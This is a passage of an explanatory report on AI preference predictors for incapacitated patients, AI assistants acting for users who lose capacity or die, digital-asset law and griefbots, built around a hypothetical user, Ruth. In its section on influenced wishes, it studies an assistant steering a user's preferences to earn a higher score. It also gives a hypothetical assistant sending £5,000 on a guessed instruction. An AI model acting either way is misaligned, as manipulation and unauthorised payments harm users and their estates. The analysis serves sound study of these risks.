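| Relatives' answers after she loses capacity | What others believe about her | They may describe their own wishes |

Earp and colleagues suggest giving medical records more influence than shopping history. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, because the records alone can't show which of them best express what a person wants. Developers could instead choose the weighting that predicts most accurately. But the usual test of accuracy is agreement with people's answers about imagined illnesses, which favors earlier answers of the same kind.

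The form of those answers may matter too, because someone who rates both comfort and long life highly has not said which she would give up. Having to choose between them would make her say, so concrete choices may be more useful to a model than abstract ratings. But even if a model trained on such choices scored well, that would not show that they are a better guide than behaviour to what a person wants, because the test would only measure how well the model predicts more statements.

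The sharpest disagreement is over social media. Several critics argue that people present an edited version of themselves online, or say what others expect for fear of disapproval. Earp and colleagues reply that advance care planning has the same problem. A patient talking to her doctor may emphasise her faith and family and play down her wish for freedom. They also cite research suggesting that some people express themselves more honestly online than face to face. These people tend to post more often and more personally, so a program might identify them.

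Care planning is better evidence than social media. Someone who fills in a directive knows that doctors may act on it, which gives her a reason to be accurate. Someone who jokes about hospital food doesn't expect the joke to influence whether doctors keep her alive. But casual messages can provide a useful check, because people write them to different audiences. If Ruth had said the same thing about ventilators to her son, a friend and a client, she was probably not just trying to please one of them.

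### Predicting a wish or finding it

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a P4 fails no matter what the patient's records contain. If they include her views on the decision, her family can read those views and does not need a prediction. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns it learned from other people's writing, so it does much the same job as a P3. The answer may still sound like the patient, so the family can't tell whether it came from her records.

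Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that Alice would refuse life support, but the prediction would leave out when she said this, to whom and how seriously.

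In a harder version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that taught it was a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She recently told a friend she had begun to doubt this, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably favour the old view, because it appears more often in her messages.

Marchegiani proposes a different tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, which would find relevant passages in the patient's records and show them word for word. The program would split the records into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It would turn the doctors' question into two opposite statements, one accepting treatment and one refusing it, and find the passages closest in meaning to each. The family would see both groups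 of passages with their dates and sources. Alice's relatives could then notice that she had told them one thing and her friend another.

They might also discover an affair, or read messages that a friend had sent in confidence. Marchegiani accepts that retrieval exposes more than a P4 would, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first. The search can also miss relevant passages.

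Retrieval is least useful when the evidence is scattered. Suppose Ruth never wrote about ventilators, but her messages contain five small clues, such as her patience during a long recovery from an operation. Each clue is 1.5 times as likely if she would accept a few days of ventilation as if she would refuse. If her son starts out thinking the two equally likely, the clues change the probability that she would accept as follows:

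- One clue: 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 60%
- Five independent clues: 1.5⁵/(1.5⁵ + 1) ≈ 7.6/8.6 ≈ 88%

No single passage would have persuaded him, and a search for remarks about life support might have missed all five. A model that combined them could therefore help even though she had never stated the wish. But the passages have to be independent. If they all came from one cheerful week after she left hospital, together they would be little stronger evidence than one.

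Marchegiani could object that the model has to learn what such clues mean from other people, so it still depends on population data. But human readers also rely on general knowledge about people. Her own example of the retriever's output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment, and her religious faith as a sign that she might want it. Neither is a statement about life support, so each counts as evidence only if we assume something about donors or believers.

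In a note, Marchegiani agrees that only testing can show how accurate a P4 would be without direct statements. She still wants it to outperform retrieval by a significant margin, to make up for the loss of transparency. Researchers could give one group of surrogates the retrieved passages, another the prediction and a third both, and see which group did best. A program that both retrieved passages and made predictions could list the passages behind each prediction, so the family could check that they were real and read them in context.

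### When the wording changes the answer

Sharadin points out that a language model's answer can change with the politeness, punctuation and choice of words in the question, and that fine-tuning can change which wording works best. Each patient's P4 would be a separately tuned model, so wording that worked well for one patient might not work for the next. He also notes that there are several versions of the P4 and many ways to build each, and that doctors would have no principled way to choose between models that disagreed.

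Earp and colleagues accept that developers would have to test the wording systematically, and add that people are sensitive to wording too. Asking the question in many ways would partly solve the problem. If a model predicted that Ruth would accept ventilation in 19 out of 20 versions, her son would know that the answer did not depend on one doctor's phrasing. If the split was 11 to 9, he should treat it as no prediction. Even complete agreement would not show that the model was right, because it could make the same mistake 20 times.

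Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions may learn to make people more predictable. It might do this while interviewing a patient or helping her plan, though it can't change her wishes once she is unconscious. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive for a patient to correct and sign. In the trials by Halpern and colleagues, choices already marked on a form changed the answers of between a quarter and a third of patients. A draft that seemed to reflect the patient's own values could have an even stronger effect.

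### Prediction and self-determination

If a program predicted Ruth's vote perfectly and officials cast it for her, the vote would be the one she wanted, but she would not have voted. The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a similar objection to the P4. He argues that satisfying someone's preferences is not the same as respecting her autonomy, which requires that she expressed them through "some specific act of self-determination". Funer and Hempeler quote Buchanan and Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Ruth's signed refusal was a decision as well as evidence of what she wanted, while a prediction is only evidence.

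Funer and Hempeler therefore put a patient's explicit instructions above any prediction, however accurate. They want more effort put into digital tools that help people plan their own care. Supporters of the P4 agree that a good directive is better than a prediction, but reply that decades of campaigns have failed to persuade most people to write one.

Earp and colleagues also agree with Annoni that autonomy involves more than satisfied preferences. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that a prediction drawn from the patient's own words shows more respect than one drawn from strangers' answers. They could add that Ruth's son also makes an inference when he works out what she would have wanted, so if prediction can't respect her autonomy, his substituted judgement can't either. Annoni seems willing to accept this, since he argues that the authority of substituted judgement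 does not come from respect for autonomy.

His objection may therefore change the reason for using a predictor without ruling out its use. Dworkin, for example, treated a family's inferences about a patient's wishes as evidence of her best interests, not as a decision she had made. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI predictions to improve best-interests decisions. This would suit English law, which treats past wishes as one factor in a patient's best interests. Doctors could use a prediction to help identify those wishes without being bound by it.

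A patient could also authorize the use of a P4 in advance. If Ruth had signed a request for her doctors to consult one trained on her messages, they would be following her own decision about how to choose her treatment. Her request would give them a reason to use the program, but it would not make the program more accurate.

### Fairness between groups

In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. A model trained on hospital records would learn this pattern and predict that a Black patient was less likely to want one. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, explains why it is hard to know whether to correct for this. The difference may reflect what patients value, in which case forcing the model to recommend such orders equally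 often for each group could override those values. But it may also reflect mistrust of hospitals or doctors' failure to discuss the subject properly, and leaving the pattern alone could then preserve the effects of poor communication. Hospital records don't show which explanation is right, but researchers could give people from each group the same careful explanation of CPR and then ask what they want.

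Equal accuracy across groups would not be enough either, because the model's errors could still put one group at greater risk of dying without treatment they wanted. Suppose a model is right about 80 out of 100 patients in each of two groups. In the first group, it wrongly predicts that ten patients would refuse CPR and that ten would want it. In the second, it wrongly predicts that 18 would refuse CPR and that two would want it, so 18 patients could be denied CPR they wanted, compared with ten in the first group.

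Ahmad argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is the worse mistake because nobody can reverse it, and that developers should penalise it more heavily in training. Suppose they count it as four times as bad as giving unwanted treatment. If *p* is the probability that a patient would refuse treatment, the expected harm is 4(1 − *p*) from withholding it and *p* from giving it. The program should then recommend withholding only when *p* is above 80%. But patients disagree about which mistake is worse. Someone who had watched a friend spend two months dying on a ventilator might consider unwanted treatment worse. People could give a P4 their own weighting while they still had capacity, instead of developers applying one weighting to everyone.

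Personalisation may also work better for some people than for others. If someone rarely wrote anything down, a P4 will depend more on the general model underneath. Marchegiani notes that the text used to train such models does not represent all cultures well. A patient from a poorly represented culture who left few records could therefore receive a prediction based mainly on people very unlike her. Old records can cause what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error, where a program presents values the patient has abandoned as her current ones. Her family could allow for both problems if the program showed which records it had relied on and how old they were. According to Marchegiani, no current method can reliably show this for a fine-tuned model.

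## AI agents acting for people who can no longer instruct them

A preference predictor would give Ruth's doctors an estimate and leave the decision to them. Her AI assistant, with access to her messages, accounts and calendar, could also act in her name, for example by paying a supplier, cancelling a lease or writing to the hospice. She became unable to instruct it on Thursday and died on Sunday.

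The assistant could carry out Ruth's instructions, such as paying the office rent on the first of the month. It could predict her wishes, for example by estimating whether she would have accepted an offer for her business. It could also speak as her, for example by telling a client in her usual tone that she will see him next week. The assistant can rely on an instruction only if the authority behind it still exists. A prediction can be accurate without entitling anyone to act on it. Even if Ruth had allowed the assistant to write as her, anything new it wrote after Thursday would be something she never said.

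These tasks are easy to confuse. If the assistant finds a note from last year that reads "sort out hospice money" and sends the hospice £5,000, it has guessed what she meant and treated the guess as an order.

### When an agent's authority ends

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit her to agreements with others. Software isn't a legal person, so a court would consider whether the people and companies that use or supply it are liable. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that agency law can help decide who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating such systems as if they were human. A human agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, which Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes as one of the highest standards of care in law. But the company that supplies Ruth's assistant may never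 have agreed to put her interests ahead of its own.

An agent's ordinary authority ends when the principal dies. Alper Law's *What Happens to a Power of Attorney After Death?* explains that in Florida, no wording can make a power of attorney survive the principal's death, when the executor takes over. The power also ends when the principal loses capacity, unless it is durable, meaning its terms let it survive incapacity.

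England's lasting power of attorney also remains valid after a person loses mental capacity and ends when they die. If Ruth had registered one for her finances, the person she named could have given the assistant instructions on Thursday. Without one, her son had no automatic right to manage her money, and a court would have had to appoint someone. Her executors took over on Sunday. An English executor's authority comes from the will and starts at death, though banks often ask for a court's confirmation before releasing money. Trustees then manage anything the will leaves in trust.

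Chest of Books' *Sec. 99. By Death Of Principal* describes an old exception for an agency "coupled with an interest". For example, a lender with the power to sell a borrower's property and recover the loan can keep that power after the borrower dies. Ruth's assistant has no stake of this kind.

Authorities differ on whether an agency ends if the agent doesn't know that the principal has died. According to LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship*, it does. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, it ends only once the agent has notice of the death. Pierce Law's *What happens if a power of attorney keeps acting* adds that North Carolina protects some people who rely on a power of attorney in good faith. Since 1971, English law has also protected agents who act under a power of attorney without knowing that it has ended. But in *Yonge v Toynbee*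 (1910), solicitors who defended a lawsuit without knowing that their client had lost mental capacity had to pay the other side's costs.

It isn't clear what would count as notice of a user's death to a company that runs an AI assistant. If a florist emails Ruth's account about flowers for her funeral, the assistant may process the message within seconds without any employee reading it. A court might reasonably decide either way on whether the company had notice. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by giving relatives an easy way to report a death.

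Incapacity is harder to handle than death because it may be temporary. In *Blankley v Central Manchester* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a client's loss of capacity did not end her contract with her solicitors, although they could not take instructions until someone had authority to act for her. A similar pause would suit Ruth's delirium, because if she had recovered by the following Tuesday, she could have told the assistant to carry on.

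### Who can open a dead person's account

Ruth's executors need her records to find her debts and property, but the companies that store those records may refuse to release them. Most American states have dealt with this by adopting a model law, the *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* of 2015. According to the technology blog veda.ng, if the user named someone through the company's own online tool, that choice takes priority. Otherwise a will or similar document decides, and if there is neither, the company's terms of service apply. So if Ruth had lived in one of these states, picked a friend in an account setting and named her son in her will, the friend would get access.

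The act's strictest limits apply to what people wrote to each other. The Alabama Legislature's *SB164* restricts access to the owner's electronic communications unless she consented in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record. CCSB's *Texas Fiduciaries and Digital Assets* (2026) distinguishes the content of messages from the catalogue, a list of who wrote to whom and when. A catalogue showing that Ruth emailed the hospice on 3 May could help her executors find a pledge she had made, but they would need the content to learn why she cared about the hospice.

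Coverage varies by state. Massachusetts had not adopted the act when its legislators filed *An Act relative to access to a decedent's electronic mail accounts* for the 2025–2026 session. California adopted a version in 2016 that helped executors but not those acting for living people without capacity. Daily Journal's *California fixes its digital asset blind spot* points out that access often matters most during incapacity, and reports that the state has since closed the gap.

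Rhode Island Legislature's *S 0592* (2019) defines an account broadly enough to cover most services that store a user's data, though its drafters had email and social media in mind. An account with an AI assistant would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a conversation with a program counts as an electronic communication, since no other person takes part.

Even an executor's consent may not force a company to hand over messages. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that federal privacy law allowed Yahoo to release a dead man's emails to his siblings, the administrators of his estate, but did not rule that Yahoo had to. England has no equivalent of the uniform act. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* confirms that some digital things can be property, but it gives executors no right to log in to a dead person's accounts, so Ruth's executors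 would depend heavily on each company's terms.

Apple and Google let people plan for what happens to their accounts when they can no longer manage them. *What Could Happen To Your Apple Account After You Die?* (Hamilton, 2026) describes Apple's Legacy Contact, a person the user chooses in advance. According to veda.ng, the contact needs an access key and a death certificate, and gets photos, messages and files but not saved passwords or payment cards. *What Could Happen To Your Google Accounts After You Die?* (Kenney, 2026) explains that Google's Inactive Account Manager can notify people, share data with them or delete the account after a set period without activity.

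An AI agent could interfere with a timer like Google's. If Ruth's assistant kept opening her email every morning, and Google counted that as activity, Google might never treat the account as inactive or notify her contacts.

AI companies offer less. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how survivors can stop a dead user's subscription and request deletion of the account, even without access to the user's email. It describes no way for them to read the conversations or take over the account. Deletion is permanent, so a relative who only wants to stop the charges could destroy something the executors need. According to veda.ng, estate-planning writers who checked the public documents of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in June 2026 found no procedure for bereaved families.

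Executors who do get access should check whether the user or the model wrote what they are reading. Since June 2026, ChatGPT's memory has consisted mainly of a summary of the user that the model writes from her chats, files and connected apps. A line such as "Ruth values independence" might record something she said or be the model's inference from a question about stairlifts.

### Old instructions under developers' rules

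OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

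An instruction is a clear signal partly because the person who gave it can correct it. If the assistant pays the wrong supplier, Ruth will complain, so if she says nothing for a year, the assistant can reasonably assume that she is content. After Thursday she can no longer complain, so the assistant can't infer this from her silence.

An old instruction is better evidence of what Ruth still wants if she has had chances to change it. She saw the office rent leave her account every month for years and could have stopped it at any time. Suppose she also told the assistant in 2019, after a quarrel with her son, to delete her diary when she died, and never mentioned it again. Even if the two instructions are equally old, the rent is stronger evidence because she had regular chances to reconsider it, whereas she may have forgotten about the diary. But she may have left both instructions in place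 out of inertia, so even the rent is only moderate evidence of a continuing wish.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the new guidance on memory and context in OpenAI's Model Spec. A model should consider whether its stored information is out of date, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When much is at stake or the situation is unclear, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

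Nobody can check with Ruth. Her assistant could predict what she would say and act on that, but the Spec discourages this too. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should consider how a user might respond after more thought, without treating its prediction as a decision the user has already made. So the assistant should ask someone with authority to answer for Ruth, and avoid anything irreversible in the meantime.

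The agent also has to work out who is instructing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Ruth's son could open her laptop on Monday and type as the user. The chain of command determines which instructions take priority, but it doesn't establish whether the person typing is Ruth. The assistant's developer could partly address this by adding a rule, ranked above user instructions, that the assistant stops work when the company receives a credible report of her death.

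Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) similarly directs Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to take special care before a destructive action, when waiting for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's reliance on rules and principles, though both approaches favour waiting in the case of Ruth's diary. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a company shouldn't rely on guidance alone. The company could also withdraw the assistant's ability to make payments or delete files as soon as it learns that the user has died.

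### When the AI has influenced the wish

The same assistant might help Ruth decide what she wants and later carry it out. Standard training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed, but an AI that can change those preferences may get a higher score by making people want something easier to provide. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what such an AI should aim for, and found that each either risked encouraging influence people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious.

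Suppose Ruth wants to leave money to a small local hospice, but because of the paperwork, her AI assistant has only a 50% chance of completing the gift. It could steer her towards a national charity whose online form works 95% of the time. At first she values a gift to that charity only 30% as much as a gift to the hospice, but after several conversations she values them equally.

| How to score the assistant | It leaves her wish alone | It steers her to the national charity |
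|---|---|---|
| By what she wanted at first | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29 |
| By what she wanted at the end | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

An assistant that aims to satisfy her final wishes has an incentive to steer them. Scoring it by her first wishes removes that incentive but can penalise honest help. If the assistant introduced her to a charity she had never heard of, and she came to care about it for good reasons, the new gift would still be worth 0.3 in the first row. A stricter rule would allow the assistant to influence her only in ways she would approve of under both her old and new preferences. That would protect her from manipulation, but it would also stop the assistant from encouraging her to forgive a brother she was still angry with, even if she would later be glad she had.

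An AI assistant's influence on a user's wishes is a more serious problem when the user is close to death, because she has little time to recognize the influence, regret her choice and reverse it. If the assistant talked her into something in her last month, its records would still show a clear wish that it had carried out perfectly. The assistant could do this unintentionally, just as the wording of a will-writer's question can affect whether people leave money to charity.

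*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people often form their preferences from those values when they have to choose. It proposes that developers instead align an AI with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. Professions already have such standards. For example, an English solicitor whose client wants to leave her a large gift should normally make sure that the client takes independent advice, however sincere the client seems.

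A similar standard for AI would separate the system that asks about last wishes from the one that carries them out, and neither system's reward would depend on what the person wishes for. The first system would store its questions and Ruth's answers, so her executors could check whether it had steered her. A person could also ask her again a few weeks later in different words. One objection to relying on roles is that the dead can't help negotiate the standards. Banks, charities and relatives might agree on rules that suit themselves and still call the result respect for Ruth.

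### Simulations of the dead

In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey addressing Gabriel Horcasitas, whom a jury had convicted of manslaughter for fatally shooting Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and her family used AI to reproduce his face and voice. The script identified the figure as an AI recreation, expressed a belief in forgiveness and said that Pelkey and Horcasitas might have been friends in another life. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and thought the forgiveness was genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one year more than prosecutors had requested.

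Wales said she had not forgiven Horcasitas herself and wrote what she believed her brother would have said, which makes it less likely that she was attributing her own feelings to him. But the video was still her prediction. If she had said "I think my brother would have forgiven you", the judge would have had the same evidence about Pelkey and could have asked her how she knew. Because the video showed Pelkey's likeness saying the words, it was easier to forget that she had inferred them.

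In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker draw a similar distinction between AI systems that talk as if they were the dead person and those that talk about the person in the third person. The second kind would suit Ruth's son better if he wanted to know about the house, because "she mentioned the house in four messages" points him to messages he can read, whereas "I want you to keep it" sounds like a new request from his mother.

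Chatbots that imitate the dead for their families are often called griefbots. Some only replay recordings of the person. According to veda.ng, a service called HereAfter AI recorded living people's answers to questions and played them back to relatives. A study of the service found that it replied with the same recordings each time, so relatives heard only what the person had said. Other griefbots generate new answers. In 2025, a journalist interviewed an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Oliver's father arranged the interview. The AI gave new answers to the journalist's new questions, so they are not evidence of what Oliver thought.

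In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska consider both the people whom bots imitate after death and the people who receive those bots. In one of their imagined cases, a dying father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a bot of himself. One of his adult children finds its messages exhausting but can't switch it off because the contract was with the father, who has died. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that both the person represented and the people who will use the bot should consent, and that companies should provide a dignified way to retire it. The father's wish to keep talking to his children is real, but only someone with a very strong view of what the living owe the dead would think it obliges his children to listen.

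Recent rules deal mainly with disclosure and commercial use. The EU AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply to many systems on 2 August 2026, include a duty to label realistic synthetic audio and video. The duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't cover someone who makes one purely for private use, such as a son who clones his mother's voice for himself. veda.ng reports that Japanese guidance in 2026 began to call for the subject's consent to a voice clone. California restricts commercial use of some dead people's names, voices and likenesses. Pelkey's judge already knew that a machine had produced the voice, and a label would not have shown whether Pelkey would have agreed with the words.

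### What Ruth's assistant should do

The following procedure is original to this report and is based on the law of agency and the evidence about final statements. No law or developer has adopted it. The assistant first ranks what it can find out about Ruth's wishes.

| Evidence, strongest first | Formality | Specificity | Age at her death | Repetition | Freedom from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
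| Will | Signed before two witnesses | Names the hospice and its share | 3 years | Once, unless an earlier will agrees | Probably good, but the will-writer may have prompted the gift |
| Advance directive | Signed, and binding if it meets the statutory rules | Names ventilation, but perhaps not for a short infection | 10 years | Once | Probably good |
| Request about the house | Spoken | Clear about the house, but not about how to pay the hospice | 6 days | Once | Doubtful, since she was ill and only her son was there |
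| Bank records and diary | None | Give no reasons | Days to decades | Very frequent | No audience to please, but inertia may explain them |

Formality matters most because it affects who may act as well as what they should believe about the person's wishes. Specificity comes next, since a vague wish needs more guesswork. Repetition and freedom from pressure help to show whether the person meant it. Recency counts least because illness can shape a late wish, but it should count for more if the person had learned something new and still had capacity.

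The order can change with the question. The will contains nothing about ventilation, and her diary is better evidence about weekend work than either document. New records could also move an item up. If her messages showed her telling three friends over five years that she wanted the house to stay in the family, Monday's request would look much more like a settled wish.

The assistant then has to consider whether anyone could undo what it is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction still reflects what Ruth wants, *d* the cost of waiting if it does, and *L* the loss from acting if it doesn't. Acting at once is better than waiting only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Take *p* as 90% in two invented cases:

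- **Postponing a client's visit:** waiting could cost him a wasted journey worth £50, and a mistaken postponement would cost £10. Since 0.9 × 50 = 45 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, the assistant should act.
- **Deleting her diary:** waiting costs the equivalent of £5 and a mistaken deletion £500. Since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.1 × 500 = 50, it should wait. It would have to be more than 99% sure before deleting became the better choice.

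The calculation applies only while the assistant has some authority left. A favourable result doesn't create any.

| Possible act | After Thursday, without capacity | After Sunday, dead |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve her records | Yes | Yes, for the executors |
| Give the hospital her directive | Yes, since she wrote it for doctors to read | No longer needed |
| Postpone meetings | Yes, if she let it manage her calendar, without revealing her illness | No, send the executors a list |
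| Make a gift or an unusual payment | No, refer it to someone with legal authority | No, refer it to the executors |
| Delete private files | No | No, refer it to the executors |
| Write new messages as Ruth | No | No |

On Thursday the assistant should only keep things as they are. It could show the doctors dated passages about ventilation, including any that conflict, but should not tell them what Ruth would choose. Her bank can pay her regular bills by direct debit without the assistant's help. If she recovers capacity, the assistant should list what it did and let her undo any of it.

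If the assistant receives a report that Ruth has died, it should stop making payments and sending messages while the company checks, because the report might be mistaken or fraudulent and a short pause does little harm if she is alive. Once the company has confirmed the death, the assistant should stop acting for her altogether. It should keep her files without reading them, give the executors a list of upcoming deadlines, and let them and the law decide who can read her private messages.

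Suppose her son then asks the assistant to move £40,000 from her savings to the hospice, so that he can keep the house as she wished. The assistant should refuse and pass his proposal to the executors, recording her request as something he reported. He stands to gain, he is the only source for her request, and the money now belongs to the estate. The arrangement may still be sensible, and the executors may well agree to something like it. If he is an executor, he should get the others' agreement or independent legal advice.

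The strongest objection is that stopping can also do harm. Ruth may have confided in the assistant because she trusted it more than her family. If she did want her diary destroyed, handing it to the executors could expose it to the one person she wanted to keep it from. A loyal friend might have burned it that night. The procedure's insistence on formal authority also favours people who can afford lawyers and know what to sign, and it lets relatives make the final decision even if they ignored the person for years.

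The assistant could reduce this harm by keeping the diary sealed and telling the executors that she had asked for its deletion, without revealing its contents. Companies could let users choose, while they are well, which files to delete at death, show them the choice again every year, and delete the files themselves after confirming the death. The procedure would still sometimes defeat the sincere wish of someone who told her assistant only once, late at night, and assumed that was enough. The argument for accepting this is that an assistant can't reliably tell her from someone who was angry that evening and had changed her mind by morning, and nobody can restore a deleted diary.
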